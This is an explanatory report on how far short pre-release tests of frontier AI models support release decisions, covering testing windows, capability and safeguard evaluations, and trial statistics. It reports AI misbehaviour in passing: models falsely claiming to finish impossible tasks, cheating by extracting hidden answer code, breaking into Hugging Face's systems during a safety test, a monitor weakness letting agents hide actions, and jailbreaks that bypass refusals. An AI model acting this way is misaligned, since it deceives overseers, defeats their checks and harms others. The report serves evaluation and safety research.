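# How far brief assessments of AI systems can support a decision to release them

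## What counts as a brief assessment, and how does it feed a release decision?

Companies that build large AI models test them before release, and many also ask outside organisations to test them. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, two nearly finished versions of GPT-5.5 to examine between 2 and 9 April 2026. OpenAI included SecureBio's findings in its report on the model, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 23 April. The released model differed slightly from the versions SecureBio had tested, and SecureBio planned to run its tests again on the released model.

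The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research that more than 100 experts helped produce, observes that companies and governments partly rely on such tests when they make highly consequential decisions about releases. How much support the tests can give depends first on in what way they were brief.

### Window, interaction and trials

People call an assessment "brief" for three different reasons, and they often slide from one to another.

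A brief assessment is sometimes one with a short testing window, meaning the calendar time an evaluator has with the model before the results are due. SecureBio had about a week. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one to three weeks, evaluators can run the prompts and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) they already own, which catch the obvious problems. They usually cannot design a new test, build software suited to the particular model, or repeat a test that broke. Some evaluators get longer. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the outside evaluator Apollo Research is to work inside OpenAI for four months. Charnock and colleagues based their comparison on published evaluation reports, earlier literature and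 talks with experts. They did not have one team test the same model for one week and then for four, so the size of the loss is a matter of judgement. They also assumed the same number of staff throughout, so their comparison does not show how much more a larger team could do in the same time.

"Brief" can also describe the length of the interaction. A test may consist of one prompt and one answer, a conversation, or a run in which the model works as an agent, calling software tools and reacting to the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes single-turn from multi-turn tests and points out that an agent's mistakes can carry over from one step to the next and compound. The tests of GPT-5.5 covered the whole range, up to campaigns lasting several days in which OpenAI had the model hunt for security flaws in widely used software.

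Finally, an assessment can be brief because it uses few trials or limited computing power. A trial is one attempt at one task. A model's output varies from run to run, so it may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and evaluators have to decide how many attempts to run. They also decide how much text the model may process in each attempt, measured in tokens (fragments of words). The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, gave GPT-5.5 ten attempts at breaking into a simulated company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. According to OpenAI, performance was still improving at that limit, so the result understates what the model could do with more tokens.

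These quantities can vary independently. The simulated break-in had 32 steps and would have taken a human expert an estimated 20 hours, so it was a long interaction, but it was run only ten times. A benchmark of several thousand exam questions has many trials that each end after one reply, and an evaluator could spend a month on nothing but such questions. Increasing each quantity also solves a different problem. A longer window lets a team build a better test, more trials make rare outcomes more likely to appear, and longer runs show what builds up over many steps. Readers therefore learn little from hearing that a model was tested "for a week" unless they also know what the testing involved.

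### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

Evaluators also differ in whether they look at capability, behaviour or safeguards, and a reassuring answer about one does not answer the others. Suppose a pharmacy owner hires an assistant. Whether the assistant knows how to mix a lethal dose is a question of capability, whether the assistant tends to hide mistakes is a question of behaviour, and whether the locked cabinet would stop a determined thief is a question about safeguards.

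GPT-5.5 went through all three kinds of test:

- For capability, the security firm Irregular set the model long hacking scenarios. It solved 7 out of 11, where its predecessor GPT-5.4 had solved 5.
- For behaviour, Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, set a programming task that cannot be completed. In 29% of samples the model claimed to have completed it, against 7% for GPT-5.4.
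- For safeguards, UK AISI looked for a jailbreak, meaning a technique that gets a model to give help it should refuse. After six hours of expert work it had one that succeeded on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied.

A refusal counts as a success in a safeguard test, but in a capability test it leaves unclear whether the model could have answered. OpenAI therefore switched off its biological content filters for SecureBio and gave UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a version of GPT-5.5 with reduced refusals. Even so, SecureBio met so many refusals on one set of biology tasks that it could draw only limited conclusions about the model's ability.

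Safeguards also include much that is outside the model, such as the software that monitors what agents do inside the company. Outsiders have seldom examined these safeguards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most have tested versions of a model remotely, without access to the developer's live internal systems. In one exception, from 21 July to 11 August 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher into OpenAI to study its internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. Remote questioning of the model, however long it lasted, would have been very unlikely to reveal that weakness.

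### From checkpoint to decision

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual process in four steps. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that safely stand in for the harmful activity, and try to get the model to perform them. If the model can perform them, the developer acts, for instance by dealing with the risk before releasing the model.

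The cybersecurity tests of GPT-5.5 are an example of this. OpenAI had defined two capability thresholds in advance, High and Critical, and a model that reaches either one needs stronger protections. A model at Critical could find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. Because nobody can test this on actual hospitals and power grids, OpenAI used hacking puzzles, imitation networks and copies of widely used software.

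Evaluators run such a test on a checkpoint, a saved version of the model. Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before launch. An evaluator who starts early gets more time, but Charnock and colleagues warn that the model may then change so much that the findings no longer fit the version the public receives. The checkpoint runs within a harness, the software that supplies tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic points out that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model together. Elicitation is the work of drawing out the most that the two can do together, through better prompts, more tools, more computing or further training.

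The developer then compares the results with its threshold. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of OpenAI's 15 imitation-network scenarios, where a pass meant at least one success in 16 trials. In the multi-day hunt through real software, it found credible leads, some of them serious, but produced no complete working attack. OpenAI concluded that the model's capability was High, not Critical. That seems a fair interpretation of the results, but it required judgment, because the threshold is described in words and no score on an imitation network corresponds to "many hardened real-world critical systems".

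The developer sets out the tests and its conclusions in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, for example, describes pre-release evaluations in several areas. The developer often summarizes outside evaluators' findings in the card too, as OpenAI did with SecureBio's.

An assessment can influence a release without stopping it, because the decision usually also covers who gets which functions and under what protections. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with additional safeguards, after an internal group had found them sufficient, and limited some of the riskier hacking functions to users whose identity it had checked. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 under a named set of protections, its AI Safety Level 3 standard. For Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, tests helped Anthropic rank the model's hacking ability above that of Opus 4.8 and below that of Mythos 5, which was most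 clearly ahead at exploiting flaws once found. Anthropic then gave Opus 5 the same safeguards as another of its models, Claude Fable 5, except that users may have Opus 5 look for flaws in source code. Searches in compiled programs stay blocked.

### What a success proves and what a failure proves

One verified success in a capability test proves that the capability exists, at least under the conditions of the test. A null result, or failure to detect the capability, is informative only to the extent that the test is sensitive. Sensitivity is the probability that the test would have detected the capability if it were there.

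GPT-5.5 got all the way through UK AISI's imitation company network in one of ten attempts. That one run was enough for UK AISI to judge that the model may be able to attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once it has initial access. If one in ten is also the true success rate, an evaluator who stopped after five attempts would more often than not have seen no success, and might have reported that the model could not do it. The imitation network had no active defenders, so the run did not establish whether the model could get through a network that has them.

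The word "verified" matters in this argument. METR (2026) evaluated a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by estimating its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated often, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted these attempts as failures, the estimate was about 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. METR did not consider any of its figures robust. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but for this it relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

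Failures need checking just as much. Anthropic advises that when a leading model scores zero over many trials, the most likely explanation is a broken task rather than an incapable model. Even when the task works, Barnett and Thiergart argue, a failure shows that the model is safe to release only if the evaluators have thought of all the relevant routes to harm and the elicitation has brought out what the model can do. Success at the proxy task must also be necessary for success at the real one, since otherwise a model could fail the proxy and still cause the harm.

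Barnett and Thiergart allow that evaluators may be able to justify the last assumption when the concern is misuse by people, because evaluators can have access that the public lacks, such as to a version of the model without safety training. When the concern is a model that causes harm by acting on its own, they see no way to justify the assumption at present. Their concession on misuse is reasonable, but a short assessment weakens it because people with bad intentions can keep trying for months after release, much longer than the evaluators had.

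The same logic holds for safeguards, with the labels reversed. UK AISI's jailbreak proved that the safeguards could be bypassed. OpenAI then changed them several times, but the version it sent back had a configuration fault, so UK AISI could not confirm that the final version worked. OpenAI reports that the final version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak that its other outside testers had found and verified, but this covers only the attacks those testers thought of. Behaviour is a little different, because how often a model does something usually matters more than whether it can. Few people would be surprised that a model can misreport its work, so the informative part of Apollo's result was the rise from 7% to 29%.

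When an assessment finds no sign of danger but is too weak to rule it out, a developer can add safeguards rather than release the model as it is. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards.

### The evaluation gap

The discussion so far concerns whether a test finds what is there under test conditions. Applying its results to real use requires a further inference. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be afterwards. Benchmark scores often seem to overstate how useful a model is in practice, while tests can miss a dangerous capability entirely, and this is more likely now that models have become better at telling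 a test from real use.

They trace the gap to three weaknesses. First, many benchmarks do not measure what they are meant to. A model can reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, for example. Second, a model can score well and still behave badly. In one study, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Third, no set of tests can cover every way a model might fail. Researchers have bypassed safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

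Few of the problems in this list come from haste. More time lets evaluators replace a poor benchmark with a better one, which helps with the shortcuts. It does little about the unforeseen failures, because no assessment before release, however long, can include the millions of people who will use the model afterwards.

Developers have begun to use real conversations in their tests. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations between users and GPT-5.4, removed identifying details, and had the new model write a new final reply to each. It estimated that about 0.056% of the new model's replies might break its harassment policy before other safeguards were applied. OpenAI calls the method experimental and warns that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased. When it tested GPT-5.4 the same way, the results did not match what that model had produced in actual use. Because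 the conversations come from users of an older model, the method also misses anything people will try only once a more capable model is available.

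## How much time do evaluators get before release?

SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5 was fairly typical. Few evaluators publish their testing dates, but since late 2024 the testing periods with published dates have mostly lasted between three working days and about three weeks.

### The documented windows

The table below covers models for which someone has published the length or dates of the pre-release evaluation period. The dates for GPT-5.5 are from SecureBio (2026), and those for GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model, are from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) includes the figures SecureBio disclosed for its time with GPT-6 Astra.

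The older rows are less trustworthy because they come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list by miclchen. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 researched the list, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. It quotes system cards and METR's reports, but miclchen advises anyone who needs verified figures to check those originals. CAISI stands for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

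| Model and release | Evaluator | Time reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruiting began in August 2022; no length of access given | miclchen |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | miclchen |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) | miclchen |
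| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Access from 10 July; three weeks of work; preliminary results on 1 August | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Access from 4 November; preliminary findings on 14 November | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days from 13 November | miclchen |
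| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | SecureBio |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days, where OpenAI had agreed to 5 | NPR |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | SecureBio | 26 October to 13 November | SecureBio |

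Evaluators may have access to a model for more days than they spend working on it. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release, worked on it for three, and delivered preliminary results six days before the launch. CAISI's week with Claude Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to make it misbehave. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 included only six weekdays. Different ways of counting might also explain the two figures for o3, since fifteen working days are three weeks.

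miclchen's table leaves out the many models whose evaluators published no duration, so it is not an industry average. Some published durations are also too vague for the table. Google DeepMind, for example, wrote only that outside groups had Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks". SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) mentions several checkpoints but no access dates. It is hard to guess whether the missing access periods were longer or shorter than the published ones, because evaluators who felt rushed and developers who allowed a month both have a reason to publish the dates.

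### What fits into a week

In a week of testing, evaluators have to connect their harness to the developer's system, do a first run to see whether the tools and scoring work, and fix whatever is broken. They then have to run the full set of tests, read what the model did, and write a report. More computing power speeds up the full run but helps much less with the other steps.

SecureBio's account of GPT-5.5 shows how much a prepared team can do. SecureBio ran four sets of biology questions, including a virology set of 322 questions that the model answered at least ten times each. It gave the model 542 more prompts to see which ones it would refuse. It also ran three laboratory-related tasks and a nine-part protein-design exercise in which the model worked as an agent. Three biologists with doctorates spent a total of about 22 hours talking to the two checkpoints, or roughly one working day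 per biologist.

Software can produce thousands of scored answers in that time, but people still have to work out what the scores mean. In one of the protein-design tasks, every run contained a refusal, but the model scored above zero. SecureBio found from the transcripts that the model would decline, offer an "alternative" workflow, and then describe something that met many of the criteria for the original, potentially dangerous request. An evaluator who only counted refusals would have been reassured, and the refusals weren't visible from the score alone.

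SecureBio ran the question sets only on the later of its two checkpoints. It did not test systematically for jailbreaks, and said this left it uncertain whether a highly motivated user could get around the safeguards. It also could not say how well GPT-5.5 would refuse dangerous requests in public use, because OpenAI had switched off the content filters for the tests, while the GPT-5.4 results it had for comparison included them. SecureBio did not blame the short window for these gaps, but filling them is the kind of work a team would naturally do next if it had another week.

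Evaluators have less useful time than the schedule suggests, partly because their access to the model is limited. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers. The developer limits how many requests that connection accepts, so testers soon reach the limit and cannot run large evaluations before the release.

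New checkpoints also reduce the time available for testing. Apollo Research received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and gave no formal assessment. When a new version arrives mid-window, evaluators must either repeat their runs or report on a model the developer has already replaced.

Evaluators hear about each model too late to make up for this by preparing a test for it. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice. Anthropic itself described the arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". Good new tests can be slow and expensive to build. The evaluation company EquiStamp received a request for a harder hacking benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive told Axios that his team would have to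 compete with governments to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

### Four days with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls GPT-6 Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". It was also the first model to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test it for biological risks. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, and then received only "4 business days (6 calendar days)".

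The public knows this because SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard that it helped to write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. In its published principles, SecureBio promises to disclose the access window for every assessment. It also promises to explain how any lack of time or access probably affected its judgement of the risk.

Losing one day in five probably reduces testing by more than a fifth, because some of the work takes the same time however long the window is. If, for illustration, setup and reporting take two days, shortening the window from five days to four cuts testing from three days to two, a loss of a third. Nobody can say what the tests that SecureBio dropped would have found.

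SecureBio's next published assessment of an Astra model gives some idea of how extra time helps. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on Monday 26 October 2026. In one test, it asks the model to get dangerous DNA sequences past the checks that manufacturers run on orders. OpenAI trains the model to refuse such requests and runs separate classifiers to block them. With the classifiers switched off, SecureBio's earlier pre-release checkpoints had refused every request on this test, but the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of them.

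SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings that Friday. It received updated configurations on 6 November, and an updated version of the model refused every request even without the classifiers. SecureBio sent its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. Versions with the full public safeguards had refused the task throughout, so ordinary users would not have got this help. SecureBio argues that the model's own refusals still matter, because attackers may get past the classifiers and developers may switch them off for trusted customers.

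A ready-made test found this problem within five working days, which supports the use of short assessments. In the other two weeks, OpenAI had time to change the model and SecureBio had time to check the change. UK AISI found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 but could not confirm that the final fix worked. If evaluators have only enough time to find a fault, others must rely on the developer's assurance that it has been fixed.

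### The 20-business-day standards

Two documents give a figure for how long an evaluation should take. Appendix 3.4 of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025), as quoted by miclchen, describes "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for "most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". AEF-1 states that "at least 20 business days are often necessary" to carry out the stages of an evaluation "when assessing substantially novel systems".

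Neither sentence sets a strict minimum. The word "most" in the Code allows for risks and methods that need less time. AEF-1 is looser because it uses the word "often" and covers only substantially novel systems, so giving evaluators a week with a minor update would not conflict with it. The time allowed for testing GPT-6 Astra is harder to excuse, because the first model to cross its developer's highest threshold for hacking seems novel in any ordinary sense, though SecureBio was testing its biology capabilities rather than its hacking.

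Hardly any of the windows in the table reach the recommended 20 business days. SecureBio had 15 weekdays with GPT-6.2 Astra. METR had 17 with GPT-5 up to its preliminary results, or 21 if its access lasted until release day, but miclchen could not establish whether it did. The four days with GPT-6 Astra were a fifth of the recommended time.

Developers can give evaluators so little time before release because nobody requires them to give more. The EU's AI Act recommends that large developers bring in outside evaluators, but NPR reports that it does not require them to. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies, and that this seems to lead to short testing periods and limited access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside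 evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

### Evidence that takes months

Even 20 business days would be too short to answer some questions, such as whether an AI model helps a beginner do dangerous laboratory work. Hong and colleagues studied this in a randomised trial with 153 novices, which ran from June to August 2025, and published the results in February 2026. Some participants had AI models to help with a series of laboratory tasks, and the others had only the internet. In the group with AI models, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, or about four people compared with five. The trial found no significant difference, but with so few successes it could easily have missed a modest one.

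A benchmark cannot replace this kind of evidence. GPT-5.5 scored higher than every human expert who had taken SecureBio's virology test, but the test does not measure whether a beginner who follows the model's advice can keep a cell culture alive. However, no developer could have held back a release to wait for the trial by Hong and colleagues. The result applies to models from mid-2025, and by the end of the month in which they published it, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

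A trial like this is therefore most useful as background. It shows roughly what one generation of models did for real people, and a short assessment can then estimate how far a new model has moved beyond that generation. This works less well as the trial ages. Longer arrangements with evaluators do exist, but they are not tied to the launch of one model as the windows in the table are. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that a team of six from Apollo Research is to spend four months inside OpenAI.

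### The case for short windows

In April 2025, OpenAI had to defend its testing times after the Financial Times reported that testers had just days to evaluate o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester in that report said "It's reckless", as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two further complaints. OpenAI had committed to special tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. These tests require custom data, outside experts and fine-tuning (further training for the purpose). According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had run them only on older and less capable models. It had also tested checkpoints and then kept developing them, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

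OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient, and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard requires fine-tuning, and that the company follows best practices and documents them openly.

Testing time probably fell by less than the contrast between six months and a few days suggests. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 seven months before the launch, but it did not publish how long any of them had access. METR had about three weeks with o3, so the testers who spoke to the Financial Times were evidently not describing everyone's experience. Still, a fall from months to weeks is large, and it happened while the models were becoming more capable.

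OpenAI's point about automation is partly right. SecureBio could not have tested GPT-5.5 in a week without software to run and score the tests, and an existing benchmark revealed the drop in refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra. But automation does not answer the complaint about fine-tuning, because the slow part is collecting the data and finding the experts. A developer who skips that work does not learn what the model could do with further training.

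Less time may also be acceptable when a new model differs little from its predecessor, because most of the earlier evidence still applies and the evaluators mainly need to look for changes. Charnock and colleagues suggest something similar about access in general, with basic access perhaps being enough for a minor update and a large jump in ability calling for more. The results for GPT-6.2 Astra partly support this. SecureBio found no distinct step change in its biological abilities, as it scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on some tests and lower on others. But its trained refusals had nearly vanished on one test. Evidence about capabilities seems to carry over from one model to the next better than evidence about safeguards, so even a short assessment of a minor update should repeat the safeguard tests.

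Delay also has drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues note that a longer window ties up the developer's staff, who have to oversee the evaluation, and can disrupt the release schedule. Giving outsiders access also carries some risk of leaks. The Financial Times' sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, and a company that waits alone gives its rivals an advantage. That disadvantage would mostly disappear if every company had to wait equally long, so it supports a common rule at least as much as it supports short windows. Longer evaluations may also benefit developers. Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluators with more time and resources would overestimate a model's dangerous abilities less often, because they could repeat tests and would have more context.

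### Waiting before internal use

All of these windows end at public release, which some evaluators think is too late. Axios quotes Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, arguing that a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) could already do harm during training or internal testing. His remark followed an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. OpenAI has since introduced alignment tests that can block a model's internal use. For GPT-6 Astra, it also restricted use for an initial period before letting more of its staff work with the model as a coding agent.

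Anthropic's chief executive went further and named a fixed period. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for AI legislation and steps that Anthropic would take voluntarily. One is to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier of capabilities before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the purpose is to slow a process in which AI systems improve themselves and then use the gains to improve themselves further.

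The promise covers only one kind of internal use. Amodei presents it as a limit on speed rather than a testing period, but evaluators could still use the time. Fourteen days include ten business days, which is more than most evaluators had with the models in the table but half of what the Code and AEF-1 recommend.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer of a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that Anthropic would go through six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and a far more powerful AI, so a 14-day wait for each would add twelve weeks. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and "a first small step", so the two disagree more about whether a step of that size is worth taking than about what 14 days can achieve.

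Anthropic has also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. Amodei says that Anthropic will extend the delay if safety and security have not progressed far enough by then.

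## What can a limited number of trials show?

Whether testing lasts four days or four weeks, the evaluator ends up with the number of trials run and the number in which the model failed. How far those numbers support a claim about later use is a statistical question. Medical researchers, who often have to judge a treatment from a few dozen patients, worked out much of the answer long ago.

### A record with no failures

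Suppose a model goes through n trials without misbehaving once. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any higher failure rate would have made the clean record even less likely. Carter and Woolson (2004) derived this formula for small trials of new treatments in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the limit is close to 3/n once n is above about 30, a shortcut medical researchers call the rule of three.

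| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Three hundred trials without a failure leave a failure rate of 1% possible, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. To show that failures happen at most once in a million uses, an evaluator needs about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

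The true rate may be far below this upper limit, or even zero, but people sometimes treat the limit as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety practice, describes regulatory guidance that uses the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects that appeared only after a drug went on sale. According to the review, this can make an effect nobody saw in the trials look more common than it is.

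Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite a study of scheming that found no cases of one misbehaviour in 2,800 runs. By the formula, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.11%. They contrast this with OpenAI's report on its o1 model, where a monitor flagged 0.17% of responses to 100,000 prompts. That is about 170 responses, enough to estimate the monitor's flagging rate on those prompts to within about 15%. A nonzero count from a large sample can therefore be more informative than a zero from a small one, even though the zero looks better in a system card.

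Trials without failures also provide little evidence of whether a safety measure worked. Reichherzer and colleagues further trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to write secure code for comparing two secret codes. Two thousand runs of either the original or the retrained model typically produced no insecure answers. The researchers needed a few hundred thousand runs to establish that retraining had made insecure answers rarer.

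The number of trials needed depends on how bad a failure would be. Carter and Woolson give the example of a cancer drug that causes irreversible hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take an additional treatment meant to prevent it and none loses hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. That is enough to decide whether the idea deserves a larger trial. For a failure that could help someone make a biological weapon, showing that the rate is below 31%, or even below 1%, would not be reassuring.

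The formula also assumes that the trials resemble the uses that matter. If evaluators ask 300 different questions once each, they learn about the average over those questions, but a model that refuses a harmful request once may comply on the tenth attempt. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) therefore gave models the same prompts many times and found that models with similar scores on a conventional shallow test sometimes had substantially different failure rates under repetition. Broadwater treats the repeated answers as independent but calls this a practical approximation, because factors such as the state of the servers can affect many answers at once. When that happens, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula implies.

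### Why one session is weaker than its trial count

An AI agent's results vary between runs even when the settings are identical. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, harness and sampling setting ten times each on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Setting the "temperature", which controls how randomly the model picks its words, to zero did not remove the variation.

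The differences between runs start small. In one pair of runs, the model produced the same first 93 tokens and then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. It then looked in a single file in the first run and a whole directory in the second, and only the second run solved the task. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical amount of variation, an evaluator needs about 9 complete runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 runs for a 1-point improvement.

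More runs reduce this kind of error, but only if nothing shifts all of them together. A session is one continuous stretch of testing under one setup, and a faulty tool, an unusually skilled tester or a slow server can raise or lower every result in it. The variance of the final score, meaning the square of its typical error, then has two parts:

error variance = (session variance ÷ number of sessions) + (trial variance ÷ total number of trials)

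Suppose an evaluator runs 400 yes-or-no trials of a model that succeeds half the time. Each trial has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the measured success rate has a variance of 0.25 ÷ 400 = 0.000625 and a typical error of 2.5 percentage points. Now suppose the model's average success rate also varies by about 5 points from session to session, a variance of 0.0025. If all 400 trials take place in one session, the total variance is 0.003125 and the typical error is about 5.6 points. Spreading the same trials over eight sessions reduces the session variance to about 0.0003 and the typical error to about 3.1 points.

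The single session gives no more information than 80 independent trials would. Adding trials to it barely reduces the error, which would still be 5 points after a million. The evaluator also can't detect this problem from one session, because estimating how much sessions differ requires at least two, and preferably many more.

The size of session effects is less clear. The best direct evidence is *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026), in which Tschisgale and Wulff gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The average score did not drift over the three months, but it rose and fell in daily and weekly rhythms. These rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variance in the series and, at their widest, moved the score by 14% of the full scale. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers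 may save computing power at busy hours in ways that lower the quality of answers, but they did not observe the servers. The sizes they report for the separate rhythms add up to a spread of roughly 2.6 points, so the 5 points in the example above would be high for server effects alone, but more plausible when sessions also differ in their testers or tools.

Other evidence on day-to-day variation is mixed. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran GPT-4.1 on the same data-analysis job over five days, including a weekend, and found the average fairly stable. *GardenBench* (2026), a daily test of many models, recorded slight day-to-day variation in all of them between 17 and 31 August 2026, with the most in two DeepSeek models. Some of that variation is probably trial-to-trial noise. Still, spreading trials over several days and setups takes little effort compared with running more of them, so an evaluator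 with a week should do it whenever the schedule allows.

### Ten attempts at a network attack

The 32-step network attack that UK AISI used on GPT-5.5 is a good example of a small sample, because each attempt is long and expensive. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a checkpoint of that Anthropic model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete it at all. UK AISI later received a newer checkpoint, which succeeded in 6 of 10, as it reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

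The three successes show that the earlier checkpoint can carry out this attack, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it would succeed. An exact 95% interval contains every true success rate under which the observed result would not be too surprising. The interval runs from about 7% to 65% for 3 successes out of 10 and from about 26% to 88% for 6 out of 10, so the two ranges overlap widely.

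Fisher's exact test calculates how often two models with the same success rate would differ by at least this much by chance. The nine successes could be distributed among the twenty attempts in 167,960 equally likely ways, and about 37% of these give a split of 6 to 3 or wider in either direction. The p-value is therefore 0.37, far above the conventional cut-off of 0.05. Even 8 successes out of 10 would have given a p-value of about 0.07, so the newer checkpoint would have needed 9 to meet the cut-off. If the true rates are 30% and 60%, UK AISI would need about 40 to 50 attempts per checkpoint for a good chance of confirming the difference.

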